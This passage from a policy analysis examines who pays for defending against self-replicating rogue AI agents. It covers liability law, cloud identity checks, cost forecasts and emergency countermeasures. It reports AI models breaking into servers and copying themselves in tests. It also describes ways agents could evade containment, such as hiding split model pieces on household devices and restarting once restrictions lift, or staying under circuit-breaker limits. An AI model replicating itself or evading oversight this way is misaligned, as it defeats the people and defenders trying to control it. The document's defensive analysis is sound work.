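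When the European Commission proposed the act in 2022, it estimated compliance costs of up to €29 billion, about 2% of the industry's €1,485 billion turnover, and acknowledged that users might face higher prices. It expected the act to save companies €180–290 billion a year by preventing incidents. That forecast depends on the sort of cybercrime totals that Anderson and colleagues distrusted.

The cost per device depends on sales. If updates for one model cost $500,000 a year, five years of support would add $2.50 to each device for a manufacturer that sold a million. A manufacturer that sold 20,000 would add $125, more than twice the price of a $55 television box. It would probably leave the market or ignore the law, and importers and online shops would then decide whether the device still reached people's homes.

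The revised Product Liability Directive lets people in the EU claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a missing security update can count as a defect. A manufacturer can't escape liability because a hacker exploited the flaw. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer.

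The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A family whose photographs a replicating agent had destroyed might therefore have a claim, but a factory that had to stop production would not. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, an exemption that might cover some open-weight models.

The United States has no equivalent general rule for software. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, proposes a compromise in the Harvard Gazette article *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*. Companies would be liable for harm their software caused unless they had taken basic precautions, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source component. Knake thinks liability for every error would "kill off software development".

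Computer scientist James Mickens replied that this would be harder than it sounds, because lawmakers would first have to define the liabilities and say which hardware and software complied. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, added that many companies would struggle even to list all the code on their computers.

Knake's safe harbour resembles the negligence rule that Varian recommended, with the standard of care written down in advance. Companies would know how much to spend, but once they had spent it, victims would again bear any remaining losses. The list of precautions could also go out of date quickly, because agents like Guan and colleagues' worm can exploit newly published flaws.

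### Cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. If a customer was a company, these businesses would have had to identify the people who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was responsible for the proposal, pointed out that other industries already had similar duties.

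The Department of Commerce's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The rule rested partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Cloud companies opposed the rule requiring identity checks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) argued that the range of services it covered made no sense and that companies could not tell what would count as compliance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted an assessment of the costs to small businesses, and said that programmes to deter abuse would work better than identity checks.

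The Chamber was probably right about the checks where rogue agents are concerned. A check when somebody opens an account could stop an agent that has no documents, but not one that uses a stolen identity or pays a person to sign up. Monitoring how customers use their servers could catch all three kinds of agent. Checks are also expensive if few customers are agents. If a check cost $2 and one new account in 100,000 belonged to a rogue agent, honest customers would pay $200,000 for each agent detected, even if the checks never failed. The checks might still be worthwhile if they also stopped fraud and other crime.

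Identity checks also reduce privacy. Mickens gives the example of a domestic abuse victim who is willing to prove she is human but does not want to reveal her name. A cloud company could perhaps accept a trusted third party's proof that a customer is a real person, without learning which person. But that would help less with tracing whoever had released an agent.

Another objection is that customers, including agents, would move to companies abroad. A different American rule suggests one way to address this. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced American chips to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign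 data centre has such customers, and should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The government can therefore influence foreign data centres through the chips they need.

The bureau had previously advised that export rules did not apply to the service of providing computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule may still change, since the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

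The rule would do very little about rogue agents as it stands. It applies above a threshold equal to about 760 H100 processors, whereas Anthropic estimated that a botnet of two million devices would provide the computing power of at most 40. It also requires information about a customer's nationality and ownership, which an agent without an owner doesn't have. A version for rogue agents would need to cover far smaller customers, and so would affect many more honest ones. If it applied to every data centre, those customers would probably pay most of the cost. If it applied only to American companies, those companies would have to absorb more of the cost or lose business.

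### AI developers

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican sponsor in the House of Representatives. If Congress passed it, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

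The word "unintended" in a clause like this one would make the developer liable whether or not a rogue agent had goals of its own, which people argued about after the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. It would also help victims of reckless behaviour of the kind Anthropic found in its own model, because they would not have to show that anyone had wanted the harm.

Other drafts differ in how much a victim must prove. A model law for US states by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm without requiring proof of negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly bill *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability if they had published safety reports and had not caused "critical harms" intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported that bill in April, according to Tech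 Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

Both proposals address disasters. The Illinois bill defines critical harms as events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. An endemic population would mostly cause harm through much smaller incidents. In the invented example from the section on mathematical models, the agents do $365 million of harm a year, but no single incident comes close to the threshold. Neither proposal specifies who would pay for that harm, so victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product law.

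The institute's model law would also void contracts that make a developer's customers cover its liability, but a developer could still raise its prices. If every developer faced the same liability, businesses that use AI would probably pay much of the cost and would pass some of it on to their own customers. That might be reasonable, since they benefit from the models.

Other bills before Congress concern control more than compensation. *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026) describes two of them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to build a way to shut down their most advanced systems, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a government agency set standards for tracking and controlling agents that work without human supervision. A shutdown mechanism could stop an API-based replicator, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can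 remove the mechanism. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, but California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Developers decide for themselves what to contribute. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to a powerful model to find and fix flaws in important software. It committed up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Credits cost a developer less than their face value because the product is its own, and participants have to pay for further use once the credits run out. Only the donations, less than 4% of the total, could be spent on staff. OpenAI's later promise of $1 billion took a similar form.

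These contributions can still do a lot of good, since one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But they do not increase with the harm a developer's models cause, and investors and paying customers fund them.

### What taxpayers fund

Some defences are so widely shared that governments pay for them. The CVE catalogue assigns numbers to publicly known software flaws, so that companies, researchers and security tools can refer to the same flaw in the same way. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the catalogue with US government money, and defenders worldwide use it for free.

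On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the catalogue would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended it by 11 months at the last moment. Members of the catalogue's board announced a foundation to look for other funding, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database in May. In Hirshleifer's terms, the catalogue is a best-shot defence, so other countries had little reason to contribute while the United States was paying. A second database makes a sudden loss less dangerous, but taxpayers pay twice for some of the same work.

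CISA, which also warns companies about attacks and helps them recover, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Defence against a permanent threat needs steady funding, but legislators decide budgets a year or so at a time. Cuts are especially tempting when defence is working, because fewer incidents make the spending look unnecessary.

A public catalogue also helps attackers, including worms like the one from Toronto. The catalogue most benefits organisations that can install an update before an agent reaches them, so the same public spending protects a large bank better than a village school.

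The British government has also proposed to reduce criminals' income by restricting what victims can pay. Under a plan it confirmed in July 2025, public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure could not pay ransoms, and other organisations would have to tell the government before they paid. If gangs came to believe that British hospitals could never pay, they would have less reason to attack them. Until then, a hospital with no usable backups would take longer to recover. Patients would have appointments cancelled, and taxpayers would cover most of the other losses.

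A ban on ransom payments would reduce the income of an agent that relied on extortion, but it would not affect one that ran on stolen computers and did not need money.

### Which rules could reach an agent with no owner

Ordinary negligence law depends on who was careless, which can be hard to establish for a rogue agent. Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication, suggests tracing responsibility through people's earlier choices. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* lists five kinds of choice: the objective a developer set, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards. An agent that nobody controls any more still has a history of such choices, but a court would need records to reconstruct it, and copies of the agent might not have kept any.

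A rule like the SAFE AI Act's liability clause requires less information, because a victim would only have to identify the model. For an API-based replicator, the provider's records could show which model had run. For a weight-based replicator, investigators could examine the files on a captured machine.

Open-weight models make responsibility harder to assign, since a criminal may have retrained the model. A second draft law by the Future of Life Institute would hold the original developer responsible unless someone else had altered the model substantially and in a way nobody could have foreseen. People often retrain open-weight models to stop them refusing requests, so a court might well find such a change foreseeable. Many developers would then stop publishing their most capable models.

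Developers in other countries might ignore the judgment. The replicators in Palisade's and Anthropic's experiments used Qwen and GLM, both from Chinese companies, and an American victim could find it hard to collect damages from either company. Under the AI LEAD Act, a proposal in the US Senate, the organisation that deployed a model may have to pay if the developer is bankrupt or beyond a court's reach, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That would cover a company whose agent had escaped, but it would not help if an anonymous person had released the agent.

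Rules for infrastructure and devices work without settling who is to blame for a rogue agent. A ban on default passwords protects a camera from an agent whether or not the agent has an owner. The British refund rule works without anyone identifying the scammer, because the payment record shows which two banks handled the money.

A similar rule for rogue agents could charge the internet provider or hosting company that an attack came from. Suppose an infected television box did $100 of harm to strangers each year, as in the earlier example, and the home's internet provider had to refund half. The provider would save $50 a year by getting the box disconnected. Judging by the Mirai trial, it would spend about the same amount on phone calls for each additional home that quarantine cleaned. If it had to refund the full $100, it would have a clear reason to act.

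Such a rule would be harder to run than the British one. A bank transfer records the account that received the money, but attackers often route internet traffic through several hijacked devices, so the apparent source may be another victim. Charging that victim's provider could still be useful, because the provider can disconnect the device. Enforcement abroad is a larger gap, because a British bank has to follow British rules to keep its licence, but a foreign hosting company can send harmful traffic to Britain without one. Internet providers could block a company that refused to pay, but this would also cut off its honest customers.

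## Forecasts of whether the burden grows with agent capability

Laws can move the cost of defence from one party to another, but they don't settle whether the cost will grow. As a share of the economy, it depends on three quantities:

burden as a share of output = attacks handled × cost per attack ÷ output

The cost per attack is the total defensive burden, including all four parts, divided by the number of attacks. Suppose a country with an annual output of $1 trillion handles one million attacks a year at $10,000 each. Its burden is $10 billion, or 1% of output. Attacks then increase tenfold in a year while output stays constant.

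| Fall in cost per attack | Burden after one year | Share of output | Share after three such years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteenfold, to $769 | $7.7 billion | 0.77% | 0.46% |
| Tenfold, to $1,000 | $10 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Fivefold, to $2,000 | $20 billion | 2% | 8% |

If handling an attack becomes thirteen times cheaper, the share drops by about a quarter in the first year. If it becomes only five times cheaper, the share doubles. Ordinary economic growth would barely change these results, because rich economies usually grow by only 2–3% a year.

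A rise in attacks does not by itself show that the burden is growing, because the trend depends on which attacks people count. An attempt that a filter blocks automatically takes almost no effort to handle, so attempts could rise tenfold while the number that anyone has to deal with hardly changed.

### Cheaper AI for attackers and defenders

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls by a factor of about 13 each year. The cost of scoring 75% on one PhD-level science test fell even faster. It was about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and in less than 18 months it dropped to 0.04 cents.

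If attackers keep their budgets the same and spend them only on AI, they can launch thirteen times as many attacks as before. If defenders also rely only on AI, they can handle each attack for a thirteenth of the old cost, so the burden does not change. It grows if attackers increase their budgets, or if defence includes work that AI can't make cheaper.

Even a small amount of work that AI can't make cheaper can cause the burden to grow. Suppose 5% of the cost of handling an attack is for things like replacing a camera bolted to a wall. Each year, AI cuts the rest of the cost to a thirteenth, and the number of attacks grows tenfold. After one year, the cost per attack falls to about 12% of what it was, but the total burden rises by 23%. After two years, the burden is 5.6 times its original size, because about 90% of the remaining cost is for work that AI can't make cheaper. Even if that work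 were only 2.5% of the original cost, the burden would stay the same in the first year instead of falling.

Epoch AI measured the price of answering test questions, which may not track the price of security work. An agent on hijacked devices would also benefit from only part of the fall in price. More efficient models would help it, but better data-centre chips wouldn't speed up a television box. Anthropic's 15 linked boxes needed over 20 minutes to write a page of text. If a model of the same ability needed a thirteenth of the computing, they could write it in less than two minutes.

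### When more investment favours defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment often favours attack at first and defence later. For example, when an army invades across a long border and both sides' forces are small, growth on both sides helps the invader, who can push more troops through an unguarded gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to fill the gaps, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

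Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that AI tools for finding software flaws might follow the same pattern. In an invented example, a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them separately and are equally good at it. Whenever defenders find a flaw, the developer publishes an update that fixes the flaw on devices that install it but also reveals the flaw to attackers. The table shows the average number of flaws attackers could use.

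| Share of flaws each side finds | On an updated device | On a device that is never updated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

On updated devices, getting better at finding flaws helps attackers until each side finds half of them, and after that it helps defenders. On devices that aren't updated, it helps only attackers, and the defenders' own discoveries make things worse. This exception is serious because, as Anthropic noted in June 2026, much real-world harm comes from public flaws that only some owners have patched.

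Even on updated devices, the benefit to defenders arrives late. An agent usually needs only one usable flaw. In the example, when each side finds 99% of the flaws, there is still a 63% chance that attackers know of at least one that defenders have missed. The example also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but programmers add new ones whenever they write code.

Many devices that never receive updates are cheap. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, security expert Bruce Schneier says that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. That is true of many television boxes, but not of routers that internet providers supply and can update remotely.

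Some rarely updated systems are expensive and important. Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks as saying that power plants and water systems often go years without updates. Their operators worry that new software won't work with the old equipment, or that one failure will set off others. A television box gives an agent little computing power and can be thrown away, but a water plant can't be discarded, so its operator would have to pay for other protection, such as isolating it from the internet, for as long as the old equipment ran.

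### Four phases in which defence could catch up

In October 2025 Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that AI could increase attackers' long-standing advantage over defenders. They wrote that an AI agent is already useful to a criminal if it is faster than people or can attack more targets at once, even if it isn't better than them at everything.

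They also described four overlapping phases in which defenders might catch up, though they called all of this speculation:

1. AI tools let many more people find software flaws. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing.
2. Companies turn this research into a routine service that any organisation can buy.
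3. Software developers build it into their work, so that AI finds and repairs flaws before a product reaches customers.
4. Organisations use AI to repair the software they already run, without waiting for the company that sold it.

The first three phases would mostly help people who buy new software or install updates. The fourth could also help some owners of old equipment whose manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting it. But Schneier, Adkins and Evron noted that a customer's own repair might be faulty or incompatible with other software, and that it would be unclear who was liable if the repair failed.

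Speed makes faulty repairs more dangerous. In 2024 a security company distributed a bad update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. Testing each update for longer would reduce that risk but leave machines exposed in the meantime. Operators of critical equipment would therefore still need people to check repairs, and the cost of those checks may not fall thirteenfold.

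### Amodei's warning of a persistent botnet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the best-known case for a growing burden in an essay on 12 September 2026, titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. He thought it might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage would keep increasing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

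World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so damage of $300 billion would be less than 0.3% of it. The world economy could absorb that every year. McAfee and CSIS estimated a somewhat higher yearly cost for all cybercrime. The more worrying part of Amodei's forecast is that the damage would keep growing.

The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models, which he thought could give safety work an extra year or two. Under his plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, the US government might let companies agree on safety standards without breaking competition law, and democracies would seek cooperation from authoritarian governments. A delay would ease the defensive burden only if defenders used it to lower their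 costs, so a water plant that went without updates for the whole year would benefit little.

For *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) asked security specialists about Amodei's warning. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched". Sabin adds that Amodei seemed to be extrapolating from an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were running in a test with their safety filters switched off.

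Others thought agents could do great damage without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The faulty update of 2024 supports his point, since it caused worldwide disruption without an attacker. Sabin also reports that researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking a link.

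Amodei's 6–12 month window runs from March to September 2027, so the quiet up to December 2026 doesn't refute his forecast. The forecast is hard to test because he didn't define a takeover. For example, a botnet of ten million devices would be far larger than Kimwolf but still occupy a tiny part of the internet.

### Whether slow replicators would lead to fast ones

A month after the essay, Anthropic's researchers described how such a botnet might begin. According to The Indian Express, they expected the first replicators to be slow and thought their appearance would be a "bellwether" for faster ones that could break into better-protected machines or steal access to commercial models. They considered a mix of models on different types of hardware a more realistic worst case than a single worm.

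Slow and fast replicators would need some of the same skills, such as setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine. A model that got better at this on television boxes would probably get better at it on servers too. But breaking into a well-protected server is a separate skill, and Anthropic's tests left out most of that difficulty. Slow replicators would give defenders copies to study and time to respond. Whether slow replicators made fast ones more dangerous would depend partly on how well defenders used that time.

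A population of agents running on different models might combine the large models' skill with the small models' ability to run almost anywhere. Anthropic's tests offer little support for this so far. Tom's Hardware reports that small models could not make useful requests for help from a larger one, even though the researchers had given them a way to ask.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest because it competes with the developers of the open-weight models it warned about. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario reasonable to consider but cautioned against treating it as a prediction. She said nobody yet knew how likely it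 was.

There is better evidence that attackers who use AI can work faster and reach more targets with fewer resources, which Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) found in cases from December 2025 to August 2026. These gains could increase the number of attacks even if no agent ever replicated.

### What could keep the burden stable

Rogue agents need computing power, and Rob T. Lee of SANS told Sabin that this puts "a clear leash" on them that ordinary botnets never had. Criminals who can afford to rent processors are less constrained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen attackers switch to open models after Claude's safeguards hindered them.

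Defenders can buy far more computing than an agent could gather from household devices. A botnet the size of Kimwolf would need more than eight years to match the processor time OpenAI used to investigate the July attack, based on Anthropic's estimate of the botnet's computing power. But OpenAI needed that much processor time to understand a single incident, so defenders can also need far more computing than attackers.

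AI can also speed up the testing of defences. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, whose researchers used Claude to stage attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant much faster than they otherwise could have. But when testing finds a weakness, the operator may still have to wait for a planned shutdown to install the fix.

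Ordinary precautions remain effective for now. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in November that good security practice would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The burden on companies that already follow such practice could well fall as AI takes over more of the security work.

A school or a small hospital can't spread the cost of a security team over millions of customers, and free AI tools help only if somebody has time to act on the results. The total burden could therefore stay level while shifting towards the organisations least able to pay. Subsidies for replacing old equipment might then do more good than further spending on tools to find flaws.

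### A forecast of 100,000 rogue agents by November 2026

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025) is a detailed scenario of how a population of rogue agents might grow, written as an alternative to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress. In it, somebody publishes a capable open-weight model in mid-2026. Some people deploy it carelessly and others release it on purpose, often with money to get started. About 100,000 rogue agents are running by November.

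| Ånestrand's scenario for 2026 | What people knew by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early in the year, a developer builds the first AI able to replicate in the cloud | Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, broke into a test server and installed another model in 81% of trials |
| In mid-2026, a capable open-weight model starts the first wave | The open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed a simplified replication test, but nobody had reported a wave |
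| About 70% of rogue agents try to earn money | The attack agent Skynet mined cryptocurrency, but people were operating it |
| About 100,000 rogue agents are running by November | Nobody had reported a self-sustaining population of any size |

Ånestrand predicted what models could do more accurately than how many agents would get loose. This may be because the agents in his forecast mostly rent their computing power. If each one needed a single data-centre processor at $1–2 an hour, 100,000 of them would cost $2.4–4.8 million a day, or $0.9–1.8 billion a year. To cover that, they would have to bring in at least as much as Chainalysis found that all ransomware gangs collected in 2025. Banks, cloud companies and victims would almost certainly notice crime on that scale, so such a population is unlikely to exist undetected. A few hundred agents that quietly covered their costs would be much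 easier to miss.

The number of agents is also a poor measure of the threat they pose. Anthropic thought a botnet the size of Kimwolf could run more copies of a model than Ånestrand's total, but his agents would have had thousands of times as much computing power.

Ånestrand thought governments could not remove all rogue agents without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so they would pursue the most harmful ones first. In the scenario, only 3% of rogue agents have destructive goals, partly because defenders concentrate on them, but the share never reaches zero because agents from other groups keep joining them. If real defenders also concentrated on the most harmful agents, the average harm per agent would fall, and the cheapest policy might be to tolerate many of the rest.

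Growth in the scenario also slows. The population would have to double about every eight days to grow from one agent in July to 100,000 by mid-November. It then takes until early 2027 to reach one million, and is only at 1.7 million by the middle of that year. Ånestrand therefore describes something closer to an endemic population than to endless growth, until a much more capable AI escapes in October 2027. His dates may be too early, but even a delay would matter, because it would give defenders more time to replace old devices.

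### Countermeasures that stay in place

If ordinary suppression failed, governments might turn to emergency measures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts these into three classes by how disruptive they are. Class 0 measures, such as closer monitoring or isolating one system, affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks or computing across many sites. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, and could affect billions of people. Gruetzemacher wrote mainly about catastrophes. An endemic population that stayed small would probably require only Class 0 measures, kept in place permanently.

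Class 1 measures work only if the agents depend on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated agent might have moved to consumer devices instead. He also thinks a swarm of fairly simple agents would be hard to eradicate, because they would be everywhere and keep copying themselves.

Containment stops agents from operating freely but may not destroy them. Gruetzemacher describes an agent that splits its model into pieces and hides them on many household devices. A small program monitors the news and restarts the agent when the authorities begin to lift their restrictions. The restored agent would be slow, but it would have more information about how defenders respond. A few surviving agents could then rebuild the whole population within weeks.

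Governments could avoid this by never lifting the restrictions. Gruetzemacher says that would be certain to neutralise the threat, for instance if they restored electricity but left computer networks disconnected until people had replaced them. He doubts that anyone would choose it unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. Much milder restrictions would also be expensive. A permanent measure that cut output by 1% in a country producing $1 trillion a year would cost $10 billion a year, about eight times the total burden in the invented example with 100 live agents.

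Temporary containment makes more sense if defenders use the time to repair machines, because returning agents would then have fewer machines to run on. Defenders could also reconnect one region at a time and check for agents that become active again, instead of reconnecting everything before finding out that some had survived.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines more extreme options for countering an AI that threatens an imminent catastrophe. These include setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, which could destroy electronics over a wide area, and shutting down the whole internet, which Vermeer considered particularly difficult. Neither makes sense against a population of rogue agents that does limited harm every day, because either would do far more harm than the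 agents do.

His third option, specialised AI tools, could become part of everyday defence. Gruetzemacher describes two hypothetical tools that Vermeer proposed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete rogue agents. "Digital vermin" would spread through computer systems and use up the resources that rogue agents need, though Vermeer was unsure they could compete with those agents. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the agents it pursued, so defenders would have to control it too. Digital vermin would use other people's computing power, which would further inconvenience legitimate users.

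Automatic circuit breakers would cost less. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and Gruetzemacher suggests similar mechanisms for AI systems, such as limits on how quickly they can act without a person's approval. He thinks organisations could install these now with little political opposition. They work better against accidents than against determined opponents, because an agent trying to evade them may learn to stay just below the limit.

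### Signs that a steady burden is starting to fail

Because the number of live agents can stay flat while the burden grows, other measurements would show a change sooner.

| Measurement | Steady burden | Failing burden |
|---|---|---|
| Spending needed to hold the number of agents level | Grows no faster than output | Outgrows output year after year |
| Agents that result from each new release | Stable | Rising |
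| Average time before defenders remove an agent | Stable or falling | Rising |
| Cleaned machines that agents soon reoccupy | Few | A growing share |
| Where defenders find agents | Neglected home devices | Company servers and data-centre processors |
| Emergency restrictions | Rare and short | Still in force months later |

The second measurement would be especially useful. In the invented example, each release leads to about 2.4 agents. If the replication rate doubled and defenders responded in the cheapest way, there would still be 100 live agents, but each release would lead to about 3.8. Investigators could detect the change by comparing the files of captured copies to find which shared an ancestor.

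Whether removal is fast enough depends on how quickly the agents copy themselves. An average removal time of six days is enough to contain a population that would otherwise double every five days, but it could become inadequate within months if a new open-weight model copied itself faster.

Finding agents on data-centre processors would be the most urgent sign. Even a few of these processors would make the surviving agents much more capable. Their presence there would also mean that they could get past the defences of owners who have the money and a strong reason to keep them out.

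Defenders could start taking most of these measurements now, on ordinary botnets. They would then know how quickly they can remove programs that don't adapt, and could tell sooner if AI agents were harder to remove.
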